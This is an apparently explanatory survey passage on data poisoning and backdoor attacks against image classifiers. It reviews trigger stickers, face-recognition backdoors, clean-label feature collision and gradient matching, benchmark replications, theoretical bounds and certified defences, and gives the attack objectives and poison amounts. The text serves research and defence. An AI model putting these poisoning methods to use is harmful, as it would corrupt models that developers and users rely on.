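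Another attack trained the network to label each stamped digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. A linear classifier cannot learn this because the trigger adds a fixed amount to each class's score. The amount for 1 would have to be larger than the amount for 0, the amount for 2 larger than that for 1, and so on up to 9. The amount for 0 would then also have to be larger than the amount for 9, which is impossible. The convolutional network learned the task with an average error of 0.56% on stamped images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the unpoisoned network.

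Gu and colleagues then looked at this network's first-layer filters, the small grids of weights that it slides across an image. Some filters appeared to recognise only the trigger. The researchers also varied the amount of poison and found that more of it lowered the error on stamped images but raised it on clean ones. They describe the attack as successful even when stamped images were only 10% of the training set, though later attacks needed a much smaller share.

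### Stickers on traffic signs

For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues attacked a network that finds and classifies US traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. They edited a sticker the size of a Post-it note onto images of stop signs and labelled those images as speed-limit signs. The results for three stickers, in per cent, were as follows.

| Measure | No poison | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
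|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, all signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stickered stop signs read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Overall accuracy changed little, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 points. A customer who checked each class separately might have suspected at least the network with the bomb trigger. Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, but this was only one photograph.

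Another attack used random wrong labels for stickered signs of all kinds. The resulting network classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. A network trained on clean data classified 82.0% of them correctly, compared with 90.0% of signs without stickers, presumably because the sticker hid part of the sign. A fair measure of a backdoor's effect therefore requires comparison with an unpoisoned model.

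The traffic-sign network had no first-layer filters that responded only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles, so the network had to build its trigger detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that activated only when a sticker was present.

These neurons allowed the backdoor to survive when someone adapted the network to another task. Gu and colleagues retrained the poisoned US network on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. They kept the convolutional layers and trained the remaining layers from scratch. The adapted network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of stickered ones. A network adapted from an unpoisoned one scored 72.7% and 70.2%. However, the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer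 the network gave, because the Swedish training data contained no stickers and so the new layers never learned to link the trigger to a particular class.

The paper's abstract reports a larger effect, a 25% drop in accuracy. To get it, Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20 before passing the network on. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on stickered signs, 25 points below the unpoisoned network's, and to 68.3% on clean signs. Editing weights is model poisoning, which someone who only contributes training data cannot do.

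### Attackers who can only add data

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a much weaker attacker, who adds a few labelled images and knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. They attacked a face recognition network trained on a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The network identified 97.83% of clean test images correctly. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 0.85.

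The smallest attack in the study used five poisoned images. The researchers took a photograph of one person, made five versions by adding faint random noise, and labelled them all as someone else. After training, the network misidentified the original photograph and 20 new noisy versions of it every time, in all ten repetitions. The only trigger is the face itself, so this is a targeted attack rather than a backdoor in the usual sense. The test was also easy, because the test images were almost identical to the poisoned ones.

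The other attacks used a pattern that works on any face. Chen and colleagues reached a success rate above 90% by digitally adding medium-sized purple sunglasses to 57 images, and 83% by blending a cartoon of Hello Kitty across the whole picture in 115 images. Of the 600,000 images, the three attacks poisoned about 0.0008% (5 images), 0.0095% (57) and 0.019% (115).

Poisoned images probably made up a larger share of each training pass than these fractions suggest. To balance the classes, Chen and colleagues sampled 90 images per person for each pass, or 115,470 in total. Their counts of 57, 115, 577 and 1,154 poisoned images are almost exactly 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1% of that number. If every pass included all the poisoned images, their share of each pass was about five times their share of the whole dataset. Even 57 poisoned images would make up roughly a tenth of the images labelled as an average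 target, because the dataset has about 470 images per person.

Blending lets the attacker use a faint pattern in training and a stronger one afterwards. With blend ratio α, each pixel becomes α times the pattern's value plus (1 − α) times the original value. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for a random-noise pattern blended into the training images at α = 0.2, which makes the pattern hard to see.

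| Poisoned images | Test α = 0.1 | Test α = 0.2 | Test α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.83 | 53.74 | 97.43 |
| 230 | 5.06 | 74.70 | 99.92 |
| 577 | 6.80 | 75.02 | 99.97 |
| 1,154 | 14.17 | 93.15 | 100 |

With 115 poisoned images, raising the trigger strength α from 0.2 to 0.5 at test time increased the success rate more than using ten times as many poisoned images did. The linear model explains this because a trigger of strength α adds αv to the logit. Even if the weight v is too small to change the answer at the training strength, it can do so when the attacker strengthens the pattern.

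The choice of pattern also matters. Chen and colleagues blended glasses into the training images at α = 0.2 and tested with fully visible glasses. With 57 training images, medium or large purple sunglasses worked more than 90% of the time, but large black-framed reading glasses worked only 7.25% of the time. With 577, every pair they tried worked more than 90% of the time. They suggest that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face, which fits the calculation above for larger triggers.

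Clean accuracy stayed above 97% in nearly all the blended attacks. It fell to 95.59% in the attack that added 1,154 images with Hello Kitty blended in at only α = 0.02. At that strength the poisoned images are hardly different from ordinary faces with wrong labels, so the model probably cannot fit them without losing accuracy on clean images.

They also tested real glasses by photographing five friends from five angles, each in a pair of sunglasses and a pair of reading glasses. For each friend, they trained on photographs of the other four plus some digitally edited images. With sunglasses, 40 poisoned images gave a 100% success rate for two of the five people, but even 200 were not enough to reach 100% for the others. Each rate is based on five photographs, so a single photograph changes it by 20 percentage points.

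Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the logistic regression example. They took a network whose other layers had already been trained on clean faces, and trained only its last layer on the poisoned data. This layer is a logistic regression for many classes, and the attacker cannot change its input features. The attack succeeded 99.86% of the time with 11 poisoned images using the random pattern, but only 92.70% of the time with 1,154 using Hello Kitty. Presumably the existing features responded differently to the random pattern than to ordinary faces, so the last layer could easily attach a weight to that response.

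### Spare capacity

A model can learn a backdoor without losing accuracy only if it can fit the examples stamped with the trigger as well as the clean ones. Manoj and Blum (2021) proved a formal version of this in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which a type of model can give arbitrary labels while still classifying clean data perfectly. A backdoor attack exists if the capacity is at least one for inputs with some permitted trigger, but no attack can meet their definition of success if it is zero. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k different triggers at once.

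In a linear classifier with d features, spare capacity comes from directions in which the clean data don't vary. If the data vary in only s directions, at least d − s remain for a trigger. In MNIST, each pixel that is always dark provides one. Manoj and Blum also proved that if d is large enough compared with s, a trigger in a random direction works with high probability, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the clean data. This may be one reason random patterns worked so well for Chen and colleagues, although face recognition networks are not linear.

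The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is at most proportional to

(D + log(1/δ))/ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. D is the model type's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs to which that type of model can assign every possible combination of labels. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so the poisoned fraction can shrink towards zero as the dataset grows.

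For a linear classifier of MNIST images, D is 785. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives nearly 8,000 examples before constant factors, far more than the dozens that worked in experiments. The bound is high partly because it has to hold for any model that fits all the training data, including models for which the trigger fails on many new inputs.

Manoj and Blum's theory assumes that a perfect classifier exists and that training finds a model with no errors on the training set. In one of their examples with zero capacity, the clean data fill the entire space of permitted inputs, and any linear boundary that captured the triggered inputs would also misclassify some clean ones. But the example only rules out attacks that do no harm to clean accuracy. A real attacker could accept a small loss, as long as it stayed within the normal variation between models.

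They also showed that limiting the size of the weights can expose some triggers. If the trigger changes each input by no more than the clean data's margin, and there is enough clean and poisoned data, no linear classifier within the limit can fit all the examples with the required margin. The victim would then see the training loss stay above zero. In practice, training on many clean datasets also leaves a loss above zero, so this would not prove that someone had poisoned the data.

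### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a trigger is no different in kind from the other features a model learns. They define a feature's strength by asking how much one more training example with the feature changes the model. If g(k) is the average output on inputs with the feature when exactly k training examples contain it, the strength is

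g(k + 1) − g(k)

The output here is the margin by which the model prefers the labeled class. For a stamped image, that class is the attacker's target.

In one experiment, researchers added a small red square to 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and relabelled them as one class. They trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the dataset, so the number of images with the square varied by chance. The more of these images a model was trained on, the more strongly it assigned other images with the square to that class. Its output on clean images did not change. Every training set was the same size, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect depends on the number of altered images or their fraction of the training set.

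In a different setup with 5% poison, adding more stamped images to a random half of the training data had almost no effect. The effect reappeared when Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data, which cut the number of stamped images from about 1,250 to 750. The logistic regression equation predicts the same levelling off, because the updates to v shrink once the model is confident about the stamped examples.

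They also compared four attacks that used false labels. With 1.5% poison, accuracy on stamped images fell to 19.90% in one setup and 49.57% in another. With 5% poison, it fell to 12.92% and 10.67%. A perfect attack would reduce it to 10%, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. Clean accuracy was between 86.2% and 86.7% in all four cases, so it did not show how well the backdoor worked.

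Some triggers exist without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a model trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, classify the whole image as a tennis ball. Earlier researchers found that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images makes models more likely to classify them as deer. Khaddaj and colleagues also created a trigger by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. They conclude from such cases that no method can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

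This argument implies that any method for detecting backdoors will fail against triggers that violate its assumptions, but some backdoors can still be detected. For example, a white square on images of nine different digits, all labelled 0, looks nothing like a natural feature to someone who assumes that most labels match what the images show.

### Kinds of trigger and amounts of poison

Researchers have developed many triggers besides squares and stickers. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) distinguishes patches, faint patterns blended into the whole image, natural objects such as glasses, and transformations that bend the image slightly. Other triggers add different noise to each image, so no two poisoned images share the same pixel pattern. A linear classifier would have trouble learning to detect bending, because bending doesn't set any pixel to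 a fixed value. Deep networks can learn such triggers because their later layers respond to more abstract properties of the image.

Some of these attacks are not data poisoning in the strict sense. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a standard set of tests, implements 20 backdoor attacks and classes seven of them, including one that bends images, as requiring control over the training process. Results for those seven are little evidence of what an attacker could do by only contributing examples.

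Wu and colleagues tested 12 of the attacks on four image datasets and four types of network, poisoning 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 10% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, that is 50 to 5,000 images. Without a defence, the success rate rose with the poison fraction in most cases. They also note that an attack's success rate often varies widely with the random choice of images to poison.

The experiments compared several ways of picking the images to poison. At 1% poison, picking at random generally worked better than picking those a clean model was least confident about. At 10%, the choice made little difference. A single success rate is therefore less reliable when measured with very little poison than with a lot.

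Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most used simple, visible patches as triggers. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full-size photographs of ImageNet.

Many tests also use more poison than an attacker would need. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) sets the poison fraction for each trigger to the lowest value that gives an attack success rate of about 90%. Its triggers include a single pixel whose colour values change by 75 on a scale of 255, and a 3 × 3 patch blended in at α = 0.2. Detectors did worse against these attacks than they had in their original papers, which used much higher poison fractions.

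## Can an attack work when every label is correct?

An attack can work when every label is correct, but its success depends heavily on how the victim trains the model. In a clean-label attack, the attacker slightly alters correctly labelled images so that a model trained on them misclassifies some other input. If the victim retrains only the last layer of a network the attacker knows, one altered image can be enough. Most early attacks failed against networks trained from scratch, but some newer ones often succeed.

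False labels can expose an attack. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) put 100 mislabelled images with a trigger among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They ranked all the images by how badly they fitted a classifier trained on 1,024 clean ones. The top 300 contained about 20 of the poisoned images, and several had obviously wrong labels. Correctly labelled poison is harder to spot. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such images. Clean-label attacks also suit attackers who can't control the labels and can only post images online and wait for someone to collect them.

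### Feature collision

All but the last layer of an image classifier turn the image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer is a linear classifier on those features. In transfer learning, a developer often takes a network trained on a large dataset, freezes its feature layers and trains only a new last layer. Two images that look different to a person can have nearly the same features, and the last layer then gives them nearly the same scores.

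Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, built a targeted attack on this weakness. The attacker picks a target image t and a base image b from the class that the model should wrongly assign to t. The poisoned image is the x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term pulls these features towards those of the target. The second keeps the pixels close to the base image, so that a person will give x the base image's label. The constant β sets the balance between the two.

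The victim then trains the last layer on data that include the poisoned image p with its correct label. If the layer has weights w, its scores for p and t differ by at most

‖w‖ · ‖f(p) − f(t)‖

If training puts the poisoned example p on the base class's side of the boundary, and p is farther from the boundary than from the target t in feature space, then t ends up on that side too. The attacker can place p close to t in feature space in advance because frozen layers compute the same features before and after the victim's training.

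Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, with a new last layer that distinguished dogs from fish. They added one poisoned image to 1,800 clean ones and repeated the experiment with each of 1,099 test images as the target. The attack succeeded every time, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the feature layers exactly. The last layer also had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples, so it could fit almost any labels, including the poisoned image's.

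When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all layers of a small pretrained network on CIFAR-10, one poisoned image no longer worked. Retraining changed the early layers, which moved the poisoned image's features back among those of its own class but left the target's where they were. To prevent this separation, they used 50 different base images and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. These 50 images, 0.1% of the training set, made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

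*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu et al., 2019) describes an attack designed to work even on networks the attacker cannot inspect. The convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisoned images in feature space, so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs. A linear classifier that assigns all the poisoned images to one class must then assign the target to that class too. A later version, bullseye polytope, places the target near the centre of the poisoned images.

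### Gradient matching

If the victim trains from scratch, the attacker doesn't know what features the network will learn. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first successful clean-label attack on deep networks in this setting. It approximated the bilevel problem by simulating a few steps of the victim's training on many networks. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimated that this took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, and proposed gradient matching, a method that needs much less.

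An attacker who could set labels would simply add the target image with the wrong label. Let g_t be the gradient of the loss on that mislabelled image. If the victim takes a training step of size α against some gradient g, the loss on the mislabelled target changes by about

−α · (g · g_t)

It falls whenever g and g_t point in broadly the same direction, so the victim learns the wrong answer without ever seeing the target. The attacker therefore alters correctly labelled images so that the sum of their gradients, g_p, minimises

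1 − (g_t · g_p)/(‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and it is zero when they point the same way. Gradient lengths vary too much during training for the attacker to match those too.

These gradients cover the parameters of every layer, so the attack does not need fixed features. However, the attacker aligns them only at the parameters of one network already trained on clean data. Geiping and colleagues proved that the loss on the mislabelled target keeps falling if the gradients stay aligned throughout the victim's training and the steps are small enough, but the attack can't guarantee that alignment. They found that on ResNet-18 the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, but turned negative after the first phase when the data was clean.

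In the main CIFAR-10 tests of gradient matching, the attacker poisoned 1% of the training images and changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 255. The attack succeeded every time against a ResNet-18 trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping images during training. When the victim used augmentation, the success rate fell to 32.5%. It rose back to 91% when the attacker applied similar random changes while designing the poison. In a comparison on ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, MetaPoison 42.5% and feature collision 1.25%.

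On ImageNet, which has over a million images, an attack that poisoned 0.05% of them with pixel changes of at most 8 succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. That share is larger than it looks, because all the poisoned images come from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an average class makes up 0.1% of the data and the attacker altered about half of one class.

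Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without revealing its design. They allowed pixel values to change by up to 32 and tried one target. The model ranked the attacker's label first in one of five runs and in the top five in all of them.

### Backdoors without false labels

Adding a trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class is not enough to create a reliable backdoor. When Turner and colleagues did this to a quarter of the images in a CIFAR-10 class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. In the logistic regression model from the previous section, a correctly labelled image with a clean logit of +4 initially raises the trigger's weight about 55 times less than a mislabelled one with a logit of −4, because the model already classifies it correctly without the trigger.

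Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method used a generative network to shift each image slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, made small pixel changes that raised the loss of a separately trained classifier. With 75 poisoned images, 0.15% of the training set, the second method had a success rate above 50% for half the classes. When the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the loss on those images stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger to fit the labels.

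Data augmentation defeated a trigger in one corner of the image, probably because cropping and flipping often hid or moved it. Repeating the pattern in all four corners solved this. Turner and colleagues could then make the trigger faint in the training images and still succeed with 300 poisoned images. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, using the full-strength pattern at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

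Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training data. They adapted feature collision by replacing the single target with images that carry the trigger and come from another class, the source class. Each poisoned image looks like an ordinary member of the attacker's target class, but its features are close to those of a source image with the trigger. When the victim trains the last layer, the decision boundary shifts to put these features in the target class, so the model also classifies new source images with the trigger as the target class.

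In tests with two ImageNet classes, Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. Accuracy on source images with the trigger fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while clean accuracy stayed at 98.2%. With 20 classes and 400 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 69% of the time for one chosen source class but only 31% when the trigger had to work on every class. The attack was also weaker when the victim retrained three layers instead of one.

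Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) report in *Sleeper Agent* that this attack does not work on networks trained from scratch. They made hidden triggers work on such networks by using gradient matching, choosing which images to alter, and retraining the attacker's own model while designing the poison.

### How results changed under common conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested how much published success rates depended on the set-up. They reproduced four attacks in roughly their original conditions, then changed one condition at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent, mostly from 100 trials with randomly chosen images. The clean-label backdoor is the method of Turner and colleagues. A dash means the change did not apply or was already part of the original set-up.

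| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard optimiser and data augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | – | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Features learned on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 | – | 2 |
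| Target image flipped left to right | 7 | 40 | – | – |

Most changes made the attacks much weaker, although the convex polytope attack worked better when the feature layers came from a different dataset. Some original set-ups also allowed pixel changes large enough to make the poison easy to see. One feature-collision image, originally of a cat, was no longer recognisable. The results for flipped targets suggest that an attacker who wants a camera to misread a particular car can't rely on poison designed for one photograph of it.

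The drop from 86% to 1% for the clean-label backdoor is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because Schwarzschild and colleagues used a trigger in one corner, which Turner and colleagues had already found to fail under data augmentation.

They also varied the size of the training set while keeping the poison fraction at 1%. As the set grew from 500 images (5 poisoned) to 50,000 (500 poisoned), the success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the clean-label backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%. Using the same poison fraction is therefore not enough for a fair comparison between attacks tested on datasets of different sizes.

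The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues limits every attack to pixel changes of at most 8. In its transfer-learning test on CIFAR-10, the attacker poisons 25 of 2,500 images. Bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the frozen network but only 8.5% when the network was unknown. No other attack exceeded 33% in either case. When the network is trained from scratch, the attacker may poison 500 of the 50,000 images. Gradient matching succeeded in 26% of these trials, averaged over three network designs, and every other attack in less than 3%. Bullseye polytope did better on TinyImageNet, where it succeeded in 44% of 25 from-scratch trials, so attacks on features can succeed against networks trained from scratch.

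### Replies and newer results

Some of the criticism came from researchers who had designed the attacks. Tom Goldstein, for example, co-authored the feature-collision paper, the gradient-matching paper and the benchmark. When Geiping and colleagues ran gradient matching on the benchmark, poison designed on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that network but only 8% against VGG11, an older design. Designing the poison on two networks of each of the three designs in the test raised the success rate to 35% against VGG11 and 41% on average. An attacker can therefore prepare for several possible networks, but this poison was not tested against any other design.

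Han and colleagues followed the benchmark's protocol again in 2026, with 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 20 trials per setting. They tested the first two attacks in the table on a frozen network that the attacker knew, and gradient matching on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The table gives success rates without a defence, in per cent.

| Largest pixel change | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
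|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 100 | 75 |
| 16 | 25 | 100 | 95 |
| 22 | 35 | 95 | 100 |

The results confirm that feature collision is weak under these conditions, but gradient matching looks stronger than it did in 2020. At the same pixel limit, its success rate against ResNet-18 was 75%, up from 45%. With 20 trials, the sampling error is about ten percentage points, so chance alone probably does not explain the difference. Details of the training or the attack code may have contributed.

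Clean-label backdoors have improved much more. Han and colleagues tested two recent methods on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch with augmentation, poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10. Narcissus uses a model trained mostly on other public data to find a trigger that already pushes images strongly towards the target class, and it succeeded on 91% of triggered test images. Wicked Oddities keeps an ordinary trigger but selects which images of the target class to poison, and its three versions succeeded on 90 to 94%. The two older clean-label backdoors succeeded less than 3% of the time against networks trained from scratch in the 2020 benchmark. However, Han and colleagues used the settings from each method's original paper instead of the benchmark's limits on pixel changes and trigger size, so some of the improvement may come from looser limits.

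## What can be proved about the harm a given amount of poison can do?

If an attacker controls 10% of the training examples, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below 11.1% on every problem. Proofs of an upper limit on the harm an attacker can do usually cover much less poison. One defence for CIFAR-10 could guarantee correct answers on half the test images only if the attacker added at most nine images, and its clean accuracy was 70%.

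### The malicious-noise bound

An experiment shows how much harm one attack did to one model, whereas Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much poison any learning method could withstand, however much data and computing time it had. In their setting, which Leslie Valiant had introduced in 1985, the attacker gains control of each training example with probability β and can replace it with anything. The attacker also knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the current state of the learning algorithm.

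The learner must find a rule whose error rate is below e on positive examples and also below e on negative ones, whatever the distribution of the data. Kearns and Li proved that for almost any family of classifiers this is possible only if

β < e/(1 + e)

Solving for e gives e > β/(1 − β). The lowest error a method could guarantee is therefore about 1% at β = 1%, 11.1% at β = 10% and 25% at β = 20%.

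The proof describes two worlds that produce the same training data but need different classifiers. In an example with a spam filter and β = 10%, lottery offers are spam and messages from colleagues are legitimate in both worlds. In world A, newsletters make up a ninth of all spam and invoices a ninth of all legitimate mail. In world B, newsletters are legitimate and invoices are spam, in the same proportions.

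In world A, the attacker replaces 10% of the spam examples with invoices. Newsletters make up a ninth of the remaining 90%, so the filter receives spam examples that are 80% lottery offers, 10% newsletters and 10% invoices. In world B, the attacker inserts newsletters instead, and the mixture is the same. The attacker does the same to the legitimate examples.

Nothing in the training data distinguishes world A, where newsletters are spam, from world B, where they are legitimate. If the filter blocks newsletters, it loses a ninth of the legitimate mail in world B, and if it lets them through, it misses a ninth of the spam in world A. More training data would not help, because the proportions would stay the same.

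This is a worst case over all possible distributions, so 10% poison does not always cause an error of 11.1%. Real data may contain no pair of rare groups that an attacker can swap so easily. Random label flips are far less harmful, as an earlier section showed, and *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that many efficient algorithms can be modified to handle them.

Kearns and Li also showed that if the family of classifiers is finite and there is enough data, the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples meets the target whenever β is below e/4. At 10% noise, this guarantees an error just above 40%, so the best possible guarantee lies between 11.1% and that figure. Finding the rule may take an impractical amount of computation. The learner also needs more examples as the noise approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic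 Bound* proves that if β is Δ below e/(1 + e), a learner needs on the order of e/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d is the VC dimension, so halving Δ quadruples the first term.

A learner that sees examples of only one class is much easier to mislead. Kearns and Li proved this limit for rules that classify an input as positive when it meets every condition in a list, where the conditions concern n yes-or-no features. A method using only positive examples can achieve a target error of e only if the noise rate is below e/(n − 1), which is about 0.1% for 100 features and a target error of 10%. The limit is this low because the attacker only needs to make one kind of false example as common as each of many rare kinds of true ones.

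### Capping the average damage

A developer can put an upper limit on the damage by restricting what poisoned examples may look like. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies a defender who discards outliers and then trains a linear SVM on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds ε poisoned examples per clean one.

Their bound relies on the fact that training minimises the loss. Pick any fixed model θ. The trained model's total loss on the clean and poisoned data together cannot exceed θ's total loss on the same data. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed that total either. Dividing by the number of clean examples gives

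average clean loss ≤ (average clean loss of θ) + ε · (largest loss of θ on any point that passes the filter)

Suppose θ has an average hinge loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any point that can pass the filter. Then three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones cannot raise the average clean loss above 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate on the clean data is also at most 11%. The guarantee for TRIM in regression uses the same comparison with a fixed model.

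Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the θ that gives the lowest bound. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted point on which the current model does worst, then adjusts the model to do better on it. The points it finds also form an attack. On two image datasets, this attack raised the training loss almost to the bound, so neither the attack nor the bound on that loss could be improved much.

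The bound is only approximate for test data. It assumes that there are enough examples for training and test losses to be similar, and that discarding clean outliers does not change the model much.

The filter removed points too far from the centre of their class, either in straight-line distance or along the line between the two class centres. In the first experiments, it used the true centres. The image datasets were the 1s and 7s from MNIST, and Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. Even with 30 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, no attack raised the test error above 4%. The certified limits were 7% for MNIST and 10% for Dogfish.

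The same defence failed on film reviews from IMDB. Three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of which have little to do with whether a review is favourable. These words don't move the two classes further apart, but they give the attacker many ways to build harmful examples that the filter will accept.

In practice, a defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. With at most five poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the image datasets. With 30 per 100, the attack shifted the estimated centres so far that the filter accepted very harmful points, and the error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. Computing the bound also requires clean data, so the bound is useful for comparing defences in advance but cannot certify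 a model trained on data of unknown quality.

### Why some datasets resist poison

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, looked for the properties that distinguish data like the MNIST digits from data like the reviews. They first worked out the best possible attack on inputs with one feature, whose values in each class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Poisoned values must lie between −u and u. Training the classifier means choosing a threshold and which side of it to label positive.

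The best attack puts all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the label that belongs on the opposite side. If u is large enough, this makes the classifier swap the two sides. When the class means are 4σ apart, the swap raises the error from 2.3% to 97.7%. If u is too small for a swap, the poison only moves the threshold, which does little harm when few clean points lie near it. A large gap between the classes also makes the swap harder.

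Suya and colleagues measured two ratios on real datasets, along the direction that a linear model trained on clean data uses to separate the classes. The first is the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. The second is the same distance divided by the width of the region where the attacker may place points. The table shows the results for linear SVMs with three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones and no defence. The added error is from the strongest of several attacks.

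| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Added error (points) | Distance/spread | Distance/permitted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

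Clean accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. Removing the 3% of emails nearest to the boundary reduced the clean error on Enron to 0.2%, but the attack did slightly more damage. The census model misclassified more than a fifth of clean records, yet poisoning raised its error by only about three percentage points. Suya and colleagues measured both ratios only on correctly classified test points, which matters mainly for the census data.

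A dataset was classed as robust if the added error was close to the amount of poison. Even the robust datasets did badly when judged by the relative increase in error, which was tenfold for 6s and 9s.

The two ratios are associated with vulnerability in this small group of datasets, but the comparison does not establish that they cause it. One test of a defence suggests that the permitted width does not fully explain vulnerability. A filter like the one in the 2017 study raised the second ratio on Enron from 0.01 to 0.11, higher than Dogfish's, but the attack still added 25.6 points of error. The first ratio stayed at 1.18, so the overlap between the two classes probably kept the model vulnerable.

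### Partition and vote

A limit on average error offers little protection against a targeted attack, because one misclassified email hardly changes the average. A pointwise certificate instead guarantees that a single prediction will stay the same if an attacker makes no more than a certain number of changes to the training set.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained such certificates by splitting the training data:

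1. Assign each example to one of k parts by a fixed calculation on its own content, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let the k models vote on each new input.

Step 1 ensures that an added example cannot move any other example to a different part. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seeds.

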